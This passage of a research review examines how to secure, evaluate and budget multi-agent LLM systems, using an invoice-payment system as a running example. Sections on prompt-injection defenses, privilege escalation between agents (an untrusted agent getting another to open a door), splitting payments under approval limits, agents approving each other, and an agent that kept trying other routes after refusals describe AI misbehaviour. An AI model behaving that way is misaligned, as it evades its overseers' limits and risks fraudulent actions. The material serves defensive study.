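Without a defense, 39.9% of the attacks on AgentDojo succeeded, and with Progent only 1.0% did. On a second benchmark, Progent cut the success rate of attacks from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent remained about as good at its tasks. The agents ran on GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Shi and colleagues simulated a careless user by automatically approving every expansion of the rules, so these results do not depend on anyone's vigilance. Most of the benefit came from the first set of rules, which reduced attack success on AgentDojo to 2.5% without any updates. But Progent cannot stop an attack that uses only the permissions a task needs, such as a payment to a false account number when the rules allow payments to any account.

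*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes SEAgent, which keeps a graph of which agents, tools and databases have passed information to one another, with labels for trustworthiness and sensitivity. One of its rules blocks moderately or highly sensitive actions that follow from unverified outside text. With SEAgent, no attack succeeded on AgentDojo or a second benchmark, whereas 39.1% of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded without a defense.

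There were no false alarms on tasks that used one or two tools, and two on longer tasks (5.13%). However, Ji and colleagues measured false alarms and attacks on different sets of tasks. An invoice is unverified outside text and a payment is a sensitive action, so their rule as written would probably block every payment the invoice system is meant to make. The company would need an exception, perhaps for payments that match a purchase order. SEAgent also allows any action that no rule covers, whereas Progent blocks it.

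Conflux checks the permissions of everyone who influenced an action. If an agent updates a customer record for Ava using a report by Ben, Conflux allows the update only if both of them may make it. In *Conflux* (2026), Buckley and Schroeder de Witt write *X* for the set of people whose information influenced the agent, and *P*(*u*, *a*) for the statement that person *u* may take action *a*. The permitted actions are

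Permitted(*X*) = {*a* : *P*(*u*, *a*) for every *u* in *X*}

Adding a person to *X* can shrink this set of permitted actions but never enlarge it, so the order in which an agent reads documents matters. If the agent reads Ben's report first, it may lose permission for an action that only Ava may take, even though it could have taken that action before reading the report.

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that, under their assumptions, no action can exceed the permissions of anyone who influenced it. The most demanding assumption is that the record of who influenced each action is complete and accurate. The theorem covers the kind of action but not the amount or recipient of a payment, and it does not cover agents that delegate to one another. They make no claim about how many legitimate tasks an agent could complete. This matters in the invoice system, where Conflux would refuse to pay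 the invoice because the supplier who wrote it has no permission to make payments from the company's account.

### Whether the benefit needs several agents

In Cheng and Tsao's experiment, one agent read email and another acted on it. Without a policy gate, two of 649 attacks (0.3%) got through. Progent's rate was higher, at 1.0%, but the two studies used different attacks and models. Neither study compared one agent behind a gate with several agents holding different tools on the same tasks, so the results don't show which design is safer.

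A gate can allow a payment of $4,400 and refuse one of $4,500, whereas dividing the tools among agents only determines which agent can make payments. But dividing the tools requires fewer detailed rules, and it can also keep an outsider's text away from the agent that acts, if the agents have separate contexts.

Adding agents also creates ways around permissions that do not exist with a single agent. Ji and colleagues showed that an untrusted search agent with no access to a door lock could get a trusted agent to open the door. SEAgent blocked the action because its graph tracks requests between agents. This was a case study, and they did not enforce SEAgent's rules when they measured performance on larger multi-agent tasks, so the false-alarm rate for a team of agents is unknown.

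The evidence supports putting a gate on actions before adding agents to control them. The largest improvement Jing isolated came from the sandbox, and in Safin and colleagues' pipeline, a policy written in ordinary code accounted for the entire fall in unsafe actions. A second agent may still be worthwhile for reading hostile text or for judgments that no rule covers, such as whether an invoice describes the right goods.

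The position of the check also matters. Surapani and colleagues point out that a check close to the orchestrator can use the task and the documents behind a request, but a component may bypass it. A check inside the payment service is much harder to bypass, but it may receive only a valid credential and an amount. A company can use both, so that the payment service still refuses a request that never passed the first check.

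### Permitted payments that add up to a forbidden one

Suppose the gate requires a manager's approval for any payment above $5,000. If it checks each request separately, an agent can make twenty payments of $4,900 and spend $98,000 without a manager seeing any of them.

The gate needs a rule that accounts for earlier payments. For example, it could refuse any payment that would bring the company's total to the same supplier over the past 24 hours above $20,000. Four payments of $4,900 would go through, for a total of $19,600, and the gate would refuse the fifth.

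A running total can still fail to enforce a limit when several agents work at once. Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, give the example of a team that has spent nine credits of a daily limit of ten. Two agents each request a transfer of one credit. Both checks read a total of nine and allow the transfer, so the team ends up spending eleven.

Human approval lengthens the gap between the budget check and the payment. A manager may approve a payment while there is money in the budget, but other payments may use up the money before this one goes out. The system can reserve the amount while it waits for the manager, or check the budget again at the moment of payment. Peng and Wu's prototype prevented this kind of overspending in a scripted purchasing test, while two existing policy tools, in the configurations they tested, did not. The test used no language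 models, which is reasonable because the problem is when the budget is checked.

Even if the totals are correct, a fraudster who controls five approved suppliers could keep payments to each one below a per-supplier limit. A second limit on combined payments to all suppliers would reduce the possible loss but might delay legitimate payments on a busy day.

It is harder to keep track of the information an agent passes along over several steps than to total the money it spends. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. The agent copies individual invoice rows into a report, then asks to send it to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable, but sending the file would break the user's instruction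 because it contains the invoice rows.

Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records which data went into each file, and it detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it could also block actions, the share of runs in which one agent caused an unsafe effect fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. Surapani and colleagues compared ten families of security mechanisms and found none that limits how much information an agent may combine over the course of a task.

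### Agents that approve each other's requests

Separation of duties assumes that the person who approves a payment can refuse the person who proposed it. Two agents may not have that independence. If the orchestrator starts both the recommendation agent and the validation agent, writes their instructions and chooses what they read, whoever controls the orchestrator controls both sides of the approval, and the system in effect approves its own requests.

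Separate credentials do not solve this problem if one agent can persuade the other to use its credential, as in Ji and colleagues' example of the door. Jing did not test collusion between agents, so the 7.7% figure does not cover it.

A better rule is that a component cannot approve a request if the proposer can start that component, instruct it or choose its evidence. The validation agent would then take its instructions from fixed code and get the purchase order directly from the company's records. The gate should also trace each approval to a person or a fixed rule. If both agents act on the same clerk's authority, their agreement should count as one approval, and a payment that requires two people's approval should still go to a second person.

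### Whether human approvers stay attentive

A person can provide the independence that a second agent lacks, but only if they examine the request. Hossain and colleagues tested how well people do this by asking 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four versions of the approval screen, with 20 volunteers per version.

| What the approver saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
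|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a summary of the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

People who saw only a short description approved more than half of the unsafe requests. Those who also saw the user's instructions and a full log approved considerably fewer, but took more than twice as long to decide. The value of the summary is less clear. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimated that it reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8.

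These rates give a rough idea of what a human check might add to the invoice system. In the earlier example, the validation agent flagged 80 of 1,000 invoices, and 32 of the 80 were wrong. At the rates in this study, an employee who saw only a short description would approve about 18 of the 32, and one who saw a full log would approve about 10.

Approvers may be less careful at work than the volunteers, who made 12 decisions in about 20 minutes, half of them on unsafe requests. An employee may see hundreds of requests with hardly any problems among them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of approval requests in one session. In 31, including some of the 80, the request did not make clear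 what the command would do. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they show how human review fails but not how often.

A long record of approvals is weak evidence that a person trusts an agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may instead reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving. Such approvals are riskier when a system turns them into lasting permissions. In SEAgent, for instance, users can choose to always allow a pattern of actions, so one careless choice can create a permanent exception.

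Refusals can be ineffective too. One practitioner in the same study said that an agent kept trying other approaches after several refusals, and that they could not tell whether it still respected the limit. After blocking a call, Progent sends a default message telling the agent to try other tools or arguments. This helps the agent finish legitimate work, but the rules then have to cover every route to a forbidden result.

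One remedy is to ask people for approval less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that request a single approval for a whole plan instead of one for each step. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) examines another approach, in which users write rules in advance. Both methods require people to decide before they know everything that will happen, so a permission that made sense at the start may not fit later circumstances.

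Surapani and colleagues recommend requesting approval only for consequential actions and showing the approver which sources influenced each one. In the invoice system, the gate could handle routine payments by itself and send an employee only bank account changes, payments above $5,000 and mismatched totals. The employee would see the invoice and purchase order side by side, and could refuse the payment, approve it once or correct the amount.

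## Measuring each agent and the whole system

A policy gate can handle routine payments by itself only if the company knows how often the agents behind it make mistakes. Narrow roles make each agent easier to test, but the system's error rate also depends on how the agents' mistakes combine.

### What makes an output measurable

Testers can score an output reliably if it has a fixed format, a stated success condition and a reference answer or test. A paragraph explaining why the chair invoice looks fine has none of these. A typed output, such as the form the recommendation agent fills in for the policy gate, is easier to score because each named field accepts one kind of value, so code can compare it with the right answer. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026) describes a commercial system whose agents return a value, a citation, a confidence flag and an error type instead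 of raw text.

Choosing the success condition is a separate step from measuring a run. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) first measures several features of a run and then states which of them the run must have to count as a success. An agent that guesses the right amount without opening the purchase order would pass a test of accuracy but fail one that also requires the right procedure. If the records are complete enough, the company can later change the condition and rescore old runs.

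Many systems have no clear statement of what each agent should do. *FLARE* (2026) notes that the expected behavior is usually scattered across prompts, agent descriptions, code comments and configuration files. For the invoice system, testers could write down each agent's expected behavior as follows and use invoices that accountants have already settled as the reference.

| Role | Measure | What testers count |
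|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Complete runs | Runs in which every required step received the information it needed |
| Retrieval agent | Recall | Relevant facts it passed on, out of all those in the documents |
| | Source accuracy | Facts that match the document it cited, out of all those it passed on |
| Recommendation agent | Correct proposals | Proposals with every field right, out of all proposals |
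| Validation agent | Missed errors | Wrong proposals it approved, out of all wrong proposals |
| | False rejections | Correct proposals it rejected, out of all correct proposals |
| Executor and policy gate | Unsafe actions | Forbidden payments that went out, out of all those attempted |
| | False denials | Legitimate payments refused, out of all those requested |

When testers give the recommendation agent complete and correct facts, its score reflects only its own mistakes. If they instead give it the facts that the retrieval agent actually found, the score also reflects the retrieval agent's mistakes. The company can run both tests to see which agent to improve.

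### Why good parts can make a weaker whole

Suppose that paying an invoice takes five steps, that each step succeeds 98% of the time, and that one failure spoils the payment. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five steps succeed is

0.98⁵ = 0.904

So about 96 of every 1,000 payments go wrong, although each step fails on only 20. *GraphFlow* (2026) applies the same calculation to a clinical system in which 97.08% of calls between components were observed to succeed. At that rate, five independent calls would all succeed about 86% of the time, and ten about 74%.

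Real failures are rarely independent. If each of the five steps fails on 2% of invoices, the chain succeeds 98% of the time when they all fail on the same illegible invoices, but only 90% of the time when each fails on different ones. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives an example in which two steps each succeed half the time. The pair succeeds half the time if both steps fail on the same tasks, and never if each fails on the tasks where the other succeeds.

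If individual failure rates stay the same, correlated failures make it more likely that every step in a chain succeeds, but they weaken retries, checks and votes, which work only when one attempt or component succeeds where another fails.

If the system could detect every failure and retry the step once, with an independent chance of success, each step would succeed 99.96% of the time and the whole chain 99.8%. Real retries help much less. *Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) compared published results for three coding agents with what independent attempts would achieve.

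| Agent | Solved at first attempt | Attempts allowed | Predicted if independent | Actually solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USEagent | 33.2% | 5, each with a fresh start | 86.7% | 49.5% |
| OpenHands | 26.8% | 5, each with a fresh start | 79.0% | 44.1% |
| Verdent | 76.1% | 3, in succession | 98.6% | 81.2% |

The agents with fresh starts fell short because some tasks were too hard for them at every attempt. Yang attributes Verdent's shortfall to failed attempts that stayed in its context and misled it on the next attempt. That is plausible, but hard tasks could explain it too. These results also count a task as solved if any attempt succeeded, whereas a working system has to identify the successful attempt.

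Dastidar gives a formula for what a check adds to a step. If the step succeeds with probability *p*, its reliability with the check is

*p*′ = *p*(1 − *fb*) + (1 − *p*)*cr*

Before the check, a share *p* of the results are correct. The check catches a share *c* of the errors, and the system repairs a share *r* of those. The check also flags a share *f* of the correct results, and the system makes a share *b* of those wrong by trying to correct them. The check raises accuracy only if (1 − *p*)*cr* is greater than *pfb*.

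Dastidar measured these rates for a check on 400 spreadsheet tasks. The check caught about 20% of the errors, the system repaired about 75% of those, and no false alarm spoiled a correct result. At those rates, the accuracy of each step would rise from 98% to 98.3%, and that of the five-step chain from 90.4% to 91.8%. If the check also flagged 5% of correct results, it would do more harm than good if the system then spoiled more than about 6% of the results flagged by mistake.

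On the spreadsheet tasks, the check fixed six results, or 1.5% of the total. The whole system scored 11 percentage points higher than the model alone, so most of the improvement came from other parts of the design. Dastidar works for Leni, the company that sells the system, and took the model's score from a public leaderboard instead of running the model under the same conditions.

### The Six Sigma Agent and independent errors

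In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) propose using votes to make each step far more reliable. The name comes from a manufacturing standard of at most 3.4 defects per million opportunities. Their system divides a task into small actions that each have one right answer. Five agents, running on several different models, each perform every action, and software groups the answers that mean the same thing. If the largest group contains at least 60% of the answers, the system picks its answer from that group. Otherwise it adds more agents, up to 13.

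For an odd number of agents *n* that each err independently with probability *p*, the chance that most of them are wrong is

*P* = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* agents from *n*. If five agents each err independently 5% of the time, their majority is wrong 0.116% of the time. Patel and colleagues report 3.4 errors per million with 13 agents.

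The paper presents these figures as experimental results, but according to its appendix they follow directly from the formula, so they are predictions, not counts of observed errors. A test would need about 880,000 consecutive actions without a mistake to establish an error rate of at most 3.4 per million with 95% confidence. The formula also gives about 1.0 per million for 13 agents, not 3.4. Most actions never get 13 votes, because the stated rule accepts an answer when three out of five match, even if all three are wrong.

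The assumption of independence is a more serious problem. Patel and colleagues defend it partly by noting that each agent uses a different random seed. But *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of AI systems in a mathematics competition, observes that a model given the same prompt repeats its systematic mistakes whatever the seed. Using different models helps, but different models also share errors. Kohli estimated that the panel of nine judges would have been right about 94% of the time, instead of 72%, if their errors had been independent. Better ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of such gaps.

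Patel and colleagues also provide a formula for correlated errors, in which *ρ* is the correlation:

error rate ≤ (1 − *ρ*)*P* + *ρp*

The paper estimates a correlation of about 0.08 between different model families. With a 5% error rate, its formula gives about 4,000 errors per million, more than a thousand times the headline figure. An algebra mistake leads to its conclusion that a system with 11 agents could tolerate a correlation of about 0.99. Eleven agents miss the target even if their errors are independent, and 13 agents meet it only if the correlation is at most about 0.00005.

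The true correlation may also be higher than 0.08. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports average correlations of 0.38 and 0.46 on two sets of questions given to 15 models from nine providers. At 0.4, the formula allows about 20,000 errors per million, or 2%. Voting would still cut a 5% error rate by more than half, which could be worth the cost for an important step.

Chen points out that a vote can only choose an answer that at least one model gave, so it fails whenever every model is wrong. Average correlations do not reveal this limit. All 15 models were wrong on 3.3% of one set of questions and 3.0% of the other. Reading an amount from an invoice is easier than many of those questions, so the rate might be much lower for the invoice system. The company could measure it by running the models on a few hundred settled invoices.

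### Planting errors and tracing them

Fault injection means introducing a known error at a chosen point and tracing how far it travels. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains that many communication faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for in a live system, so testers inject them instead. To test the invoice system, they could take 100 invoices it had handled correctly, change the amount in the retrieval agent's message and rerun them with a dummy payment tool. They would then count how many errors the validation agent stopped, how many the gate stopped and how many led to a payment.

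Tracing an error requires a record of the normal run for comparison. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that can alter model calls, tool calls and messages between agents, and saves matching records of the normal and altered runs. Users still have to compare the records themselves.

In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) defined 15 types of fault. Some affect a single agent, such as a made-up fact, a lost memory or a wrong value in a tool call. Others affect how agents work together, such as unclear roles, contradictory instructions or endless loops of messages. The researchers introduced the faults by editing prompts, rewriting outputs or changing how messages traveled.

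They tested three systems, each with GPT-5 and then with the weaker DeepSeek-V3:

- **MetaGPT** passes work along a fixed line of agents. It wrote code for 164 programming problems.
- **Table-Critic** has a judge that can send an answer back for correction. It answered 400 questions about tables.
- **Camel** pairs an agent that gives instructions with one that carries them out. It attempted 251 online shopping tasks.

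The main measure was the robustness score. Among the tasks the system solved without a fault, this is the share it still solved with one. Each range below covers both models. If a row combines several faults, its range covers all of them.

| Fault | MetaGPT | Table-Critic |
|---|---|---|
| A plan that no agent can carry out | 44–56% | Over 89% |
| An agent with a confused role | 24–32% | 79–91% |
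| An agent told to trust another without checking | 0% | 6–71% |
| A contradictory or vague task | 14% or less | 17–41% |
| Repeated or misdirected messages | Over 93% | Not tested |

MetaGPT resisted the message faults because ordinary code removed duplicate messages and ignored those meant for other agents. It did worst when the fault was in the instructions, because later agents built on the mistake. Jia and colleagues conclude that a loop in which one agent can send back another's work prevents many such failures.

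The stronger model was sometimes less robust. When a fault gave Table-Critic's judge an instruction to trust the answers it was meant to check, the score was 70.6% with DeepSeek-V3 and 6.3% with GPT-5. GPT-5 followed the false instruction, while DeepSeek-V3 often ignored it. Restricting who can change the judge's prompt is a better precaution than choosing a less obedient model, which might also ignore legitimate instructions.

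Jia and colleagues also measured whether the task succeeded after a local repair. The systems corrected every tool error that triggered a repair, but all we know about the final results is that more than 61% of those tasks succeeded. An agent can fix its mistake too late to keep it from affecting the rest of the work.

The comparison between systems is weak evidence that the loop made the difference, because each system had a different kind of task. Each task also ran only once per condition, so a system might have failed some tasks on a second run that it solved the first time, even without a fault. This matters most for Camel, which solved only 33% to 38% of its tasks to begin with.

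Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, also found that a system's structure affects how well it tolerates errors. They introduced errors into six systems performing four kinds of task. Performance fell by 5.5% in a hierarchy with one agent above two others that worked together, and by 10.5% and 23.7% in two other structures. An additional agent that reviewed messages corrected up to 96.4% of the errors.

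### Accepting an answer or asking a person

A company does not need an agent that is always right if it can tell which answers to send to a person. READY, the method that Chatrath and colleagues propose, sets a rule for this. The agent states its confidence in each answer. The system accepts the answer if the confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise sends it to a reviewer. The reliability of the combined system is

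*R* = *ca* + (1 − *c*)*h*

Here *c* is the share of answers the system accepts, *a* is the share of accepted answers that are right, and *h* is the share of the remaining cases that the reviewer gets right.

READY tests a rule in stages:

1. The company sets a reliability target and runs the agent on cases with known answers.
2. It uses half of the cases to find the threshold that meets the target with the least human review.
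3. It fixes the threshold and applies it to the other half.
4. The rule qualifies only if the lower end of the confidence interval for its reliability meets the target.

Chatrath and colleagues applied READY to 16 agent systems and 750 questions about patients' medical records. GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of the cases they used to choose thresholds, and Claude Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of cases to a person and Sonnet 5 had to send 29.6%. Sonnet 5's stated confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. About 84% of its accepted answers were right, compared with about 78% for GPT-5.4.

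One rule that had looked good enough on the first half of the cases failed on the second. With this rule, GLM-5.2 sent only 10.9% of cases to a person and reached an estimated reliability of 76.2%, but the lower end of the interval was 72.5%, too low to qualify. Across all the targets tested, only 46% of rules qualified when their thresholds were chosen to just meet the target on the first half. Adding a margin of five percentage points raised this to 95%.

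No clinicians took part in the review, and Chatrath and colleagues assumed that clinicians would get 90% of the cases right. Sonnet 5's rule would still qualify if they got only 67.7% right, but GPT-5.4's would need 80.5%. The 90% figure may be too high because reviewers would see the cases on which the agent was least certain. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers also missed unsafe requests, even with the most helpful approval screen.

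The target should depend on how much harm each kind of mistake does. For an invoice system, many unnecessary reviews might be better than one payment to a fraudster. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) similarly argues that the number of votes a panel of models should require depends on how harmful false acceptance is compared with false rejection, and on how often the panel's members make the same mistake.

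### When a good score makes the system worse

In the READY study, Gemini 3.1 Pro qualified by sending every case to a person, so its 90% score was the assumed accuracy of the human reviewers. Chatrath and colleagues note that this is not a real deployment, and they compare systems by how much human review each needs as well as by whether it qualifies.

Any agent can have a similar problem if engineers tune it to one measure. A validation agent that rejects every proposal never misses an error. A retrieval agent that passes on every document has perfect recall, but it gives the other agents more to read and more outside text that might mislead them. A recommendation agent that always proposes the purchase order total will rarely fail the validation agent's check, even when the supplier has delivered only half the goods.

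Measuring both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections exposes the most obvious failures. Dastidar tested a component meant to reject questions based on made-up facts, and it rejected 98 of 100. A component that rejected everything would have scored 100, so Dastidar also gave it 100 legitimate expert questions. It rejected none, so its false rejection rate for questions of that kind is probably 3.6% or less. The legitimate questions did not imitate the style of the misleading ones, so the test may have been too easy.

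Even two good measures may not predict the effect on the whole system. Suppose that in the earlier example, where 40 of 1,000 invoices are wrong, an employee has time to examine 100 flagged invoices properly and approves the rest unread. The company is choosing between validator A, from that example, and a stricter validator, B.

| | Validator A | Validator B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong invoices flagged | 80% | 95% |
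| Correct invoices flagged | 5% | 40% |
| Total flags | 80 | 422 |
| Wrong payments after review | 8 | 31 |

Validator B misses two wrong invoices, while A misses eight. But B flags so many invoices that the employee examines fewer than a quarter of them, and about 29 of the wrong invoices B flagged are paid anyway. If the company instead held the flagged invoices that the employee didn't examine, it would avoid those wrong payments but delay about 290 legitimate ones.

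Testers can find this problem with an end-to-end test that includes the employee and a realistic mix of invoices. They would count wrong payments, unpaid legitimate invoices, hours of review and days to payment. They could then change one agent at a time and repeat the test. A new validator that misses fewer errors would not be an improvement if wrong payments or delays increased.

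## Accuracy and cost compared with a single agent

A company with an end-to-end test for its invoice system can also use that test to check whether a single agent with the same tools would do the job as well for less money. Many researchers have made this comparison, and their results vary with the task and with how much they let the single agent spend.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

A team of five agents makes at least five model calls where a single agent may make only one, so if the team does better, the reason may be the division of work or the extra attempts. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, separates the two using results from an earlier study of debate. On average, a single answer from one model was right 67.0% of the time, while five agents that debated one another reached 71.5%. A majority vote among the five agents' opening answers, before any debate, reached 74.7%.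 The vote also required fewer model calls, since the debate began with the same five answers.

Unequal access to tools can also distort a comparison. If the multi-agent team can open purchase orders and the single agent cannot, the test mostly measures how much access to purchase orders helps.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists six resources to record: thinking tokens (those a model spends on reasoning before it answers), total tokens, money, time, independent attempts, and calls to tools or outside checks. No experiment can equalize all six, so the proposed rule sets different conditions for finding a gain and for ruling one out. A gain counts only if the multi-agent team beats a baseline that used at least as much of the chosen resources. A gain is ruled out if a baseline did just as well as the team while using no more of those resources. Any other result is inconclusive.

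Debating agents spend tokens on reading one another as well as on answering. If *K* agents debate for *T* rounds and each reads the others' latest messages, the debate uses as many tokens as *k* independent attempts, where

*k* = *KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*

and *r* is the share of an attempt's tokens that belongs to the answer, not the prompt. With five agents, three rounds and an *r* of 0.2, *k* is 15 + 8, or 23. A vote with the same token budget would therefore have 23 attempts, not five.

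Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 account of its own multi-agent research system for a 15-fold increase in token use, but do not state the baseline. According to Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Anthropic also argued that much of the apparent advantage of multi-agent systems comes from the extra computation.

### Where a team helped and where it hurt

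Kim and colleagues tested up to nine models on six kinds of task, running each model alone and in all four arrangements with the same prompts and tools. The table compares a single agent with a centralized team, the arrangement the invoice system uses.

| Task | Single agent | Centralized team | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +28.2 |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | 31.9% | +0.1 |
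| Office work, such as email and scheduling | 62.9% | 62.1% | −0.8 |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | 50.6% | −1.6 |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% | −6.6 |
| Planning how to craft items in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | −28.6 |

The bug-fixing and command-line results come from only 20 tasks each, so those differences are uncertain. The differences in finance and planning are too large to dismiss, and Kim and colleagues read the traces to find their causes.

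When a centralized team of three agents crafted a stone wall, it spent much of its effort on messages, and only one agent did necessary work. The second researched the recipe, although looking it up took no time, and the third checked the inventory, which every agent could already see. A single agent given the same task looked up the recipe, moved the stone to the crafting grid and made the wall.

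The finance questions suited a team better. A single agent searched for news of a merger, then for company filings, and then followed one lead after another without searching broadly enough. In the centralized team, one agent studied news and regulation, another read the filings, and a third assessed the effect on the company's operations. The orchestrator then combined their findings.

Difficulty alone does not explain the contrast, since Kim and colleagues scored the two tasks almost equally for complexity (0.41 for finance and 0.42 for planning). The finance questions had parts that agents could work on separately, whereas each crafting step depended on the one before. Paying an invoice is closer to the crafting tasks, since most of its steps must happen in order.

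Teams also took many more turns to finish. A single agent averaged 7.2 turns and a centralized team 27.7, or 285% more. The increase ranged from 58% for independent agents to 515% for the hybrid arrangement. For the same number of tokens, a single agent completed about three times as many tasks as a centralized team.

It is unclear how closely the budgets matched. Kim and colleagues write that they equalized the total number of steps and the reasoning tokens. But their settings allowed a single agent 10 steps, while the three workers in a centralized team could take a total of up to 45 (three steps each in as many as five rounds). They also put the teams' token budgets at 1.6 to 6.2 times that of a single agent. If the teams did have larger budgets, that strengthens the planning result, since they still did far worse, but weakens the finance result, since some of the gain may have come from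 the extra steps.

Kim and colleagues' rule of thumb is that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. They call this their most robust finding, but the corresponding term in their statistical model is not significant after they account for having only six sets of tasks (*p* = 0.105). The rule also has exceptions in both directions. On command-line tasks, a single agent succeeded only 34.4% of the time, yet a centralized team did worse. On office work, a single agent scored 62.9%, well above the threshold, but a decentralized team scored 66.4%.

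The main results come from models such as GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are now well behind the best, but Kim and colleagues also tested three newer models on the web questions. With GPT-5.2, the best team scored 48% and a single agent scored 45%, a difference that could easily be chance on 100 questions. The gain was larger with Gemini 3.0 Pro (from 36% to 50%) and Gemini 3.0 Flash (from 34% to 48%), and all four team arrangements beat the single agent with both models. Teams could therefore still help better models, at least for web research. The formula that Kim and colleagues had fitted to the older models predicted that the hybrid arrangement would be best for all three newer ones, but it was best for none.

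### The 17-fold figure is not an error rate

Kim and colleagues also report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2-fold and centralized teams 4.4-fold. These figures cannot be ratios of task failure rates. A single agent failed on about 53% of tasks, so even a team that failed every task would fail less than twice as often.

The two figures come from an analysis of the tokens in the traces. They estimate how much extra work results when coordination between agents breaks down. For failed tasks, Kim and colleagues use a different ratio:

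error amplification = team's error rate / single agent's error rate

They put this ratio at about 1.1 to 1.3, but it varies considerably by task. Based on the scores in the table, a centralized team made 0.57 times as many errors as a single agent on finance (error rates of 36.9% and 65.1%) and 1.66 times as many on planning (71.8% and 43.2%).

The misreading is easy to make because the paper says that individual mistakes "cascade to the final output" when agents work independently. But the trace-based measure did not by itself predict how often a system succeeded once the statistical model included the other measures of coordination (*p* = 0.658). The gap between 17.2 and 4.4 may still mean that an orchestrator prevents wasted work by reviewing results before combining them, but it does not mean that a company would make 17 times as many wrong payments if its agents worked independently.

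### Debate compared with more thinking or more attempts

Much of the research on matched budgets concerns debate. These studies have limited relevance to a team whose members have different tools and sources, but they are the best evidence on whether discussion itself improves an answer.

Tran and Kiela gave single agents and teams the same limit on thinking tokens. A single agent could use the whole allowance in one call, while a team had to divide it. The questions required combining several facts, and no agent had tools. The teams included a debate team, a sequential team in which each agent solved one step and passed its result on, and a team with specialized roles: two solvers, a fact extractor and a skeptic. The table shows the average accuracy over four models and two sets of questions.

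| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential team | Specialized roles | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 36.3% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.1% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.3% | 42.0% |

With only 100 tokens, neither a single agent nor a team could reason much. At every higher token limit, the single agent was either the best system or statistically indistinguishable from the best. The teams with roles and debate had almost caught up by 10,000 tokens, so the result is a strong reason not to pay more for a team but only weak evidence that teams reason worse.

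Single agents often used far less than the limit allowed. With a limit of 1,000, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced about half as much visible reasoning alone as in the sequential team. Alone, it still correctly answered 124 questions that the team got wrong, and missed 72 that the team got right. The team considered about twice as many people, places and other entities, which sometimes led it to an answer that the single agent had missed, but it also drifted from the question more easily. In 23 cases the correct answer appeared in the team's reasoning but not in its final response.

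Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's November 2026 audit covers 516 multi-agent configurations from nine studies, including those of Tran and Kiela and of Kim and colleagues. Compared with baselines that had repeated attempts or a shared budget, the multi-agent systems scored 4.2 points lower on average and failed to outscore the baseline in 74% of comparisons. In 123 comparisons, a multi-agent system beat a single attempt by one model, but 53 of those leads disappeared when the baseline also had several attempts. Most of those 53 leads were originally so small that they could have been due to chance.

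The nine studies are not a representative sample. Six were designed to test skeptical claims about multi-agent systems, and one supplied 180 of the 516 configurations. The audit also includes only the bug-fixing and command-line results from Kim and colleagues, so the average excludes their large gain on finance. The 4.2-point deficit applies to these studies, and a well-chosen team on a suitable task could do much better.

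One of the nine, *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026), had a positive result. It compared methods by estimated computing time, including the time needed to move a model's weights through memory. Llama 3.1 70B answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. A single answer was right 64.3% of the time. With up to about 20 times as much computing time, voting over repeated attempts reached 68.7%, debate 70.0%, and mixture-of-agents 71.4%. In mixture-of-agents, several copies of a model answer a question, further copies read and improve those answers, and a final copy combines them.

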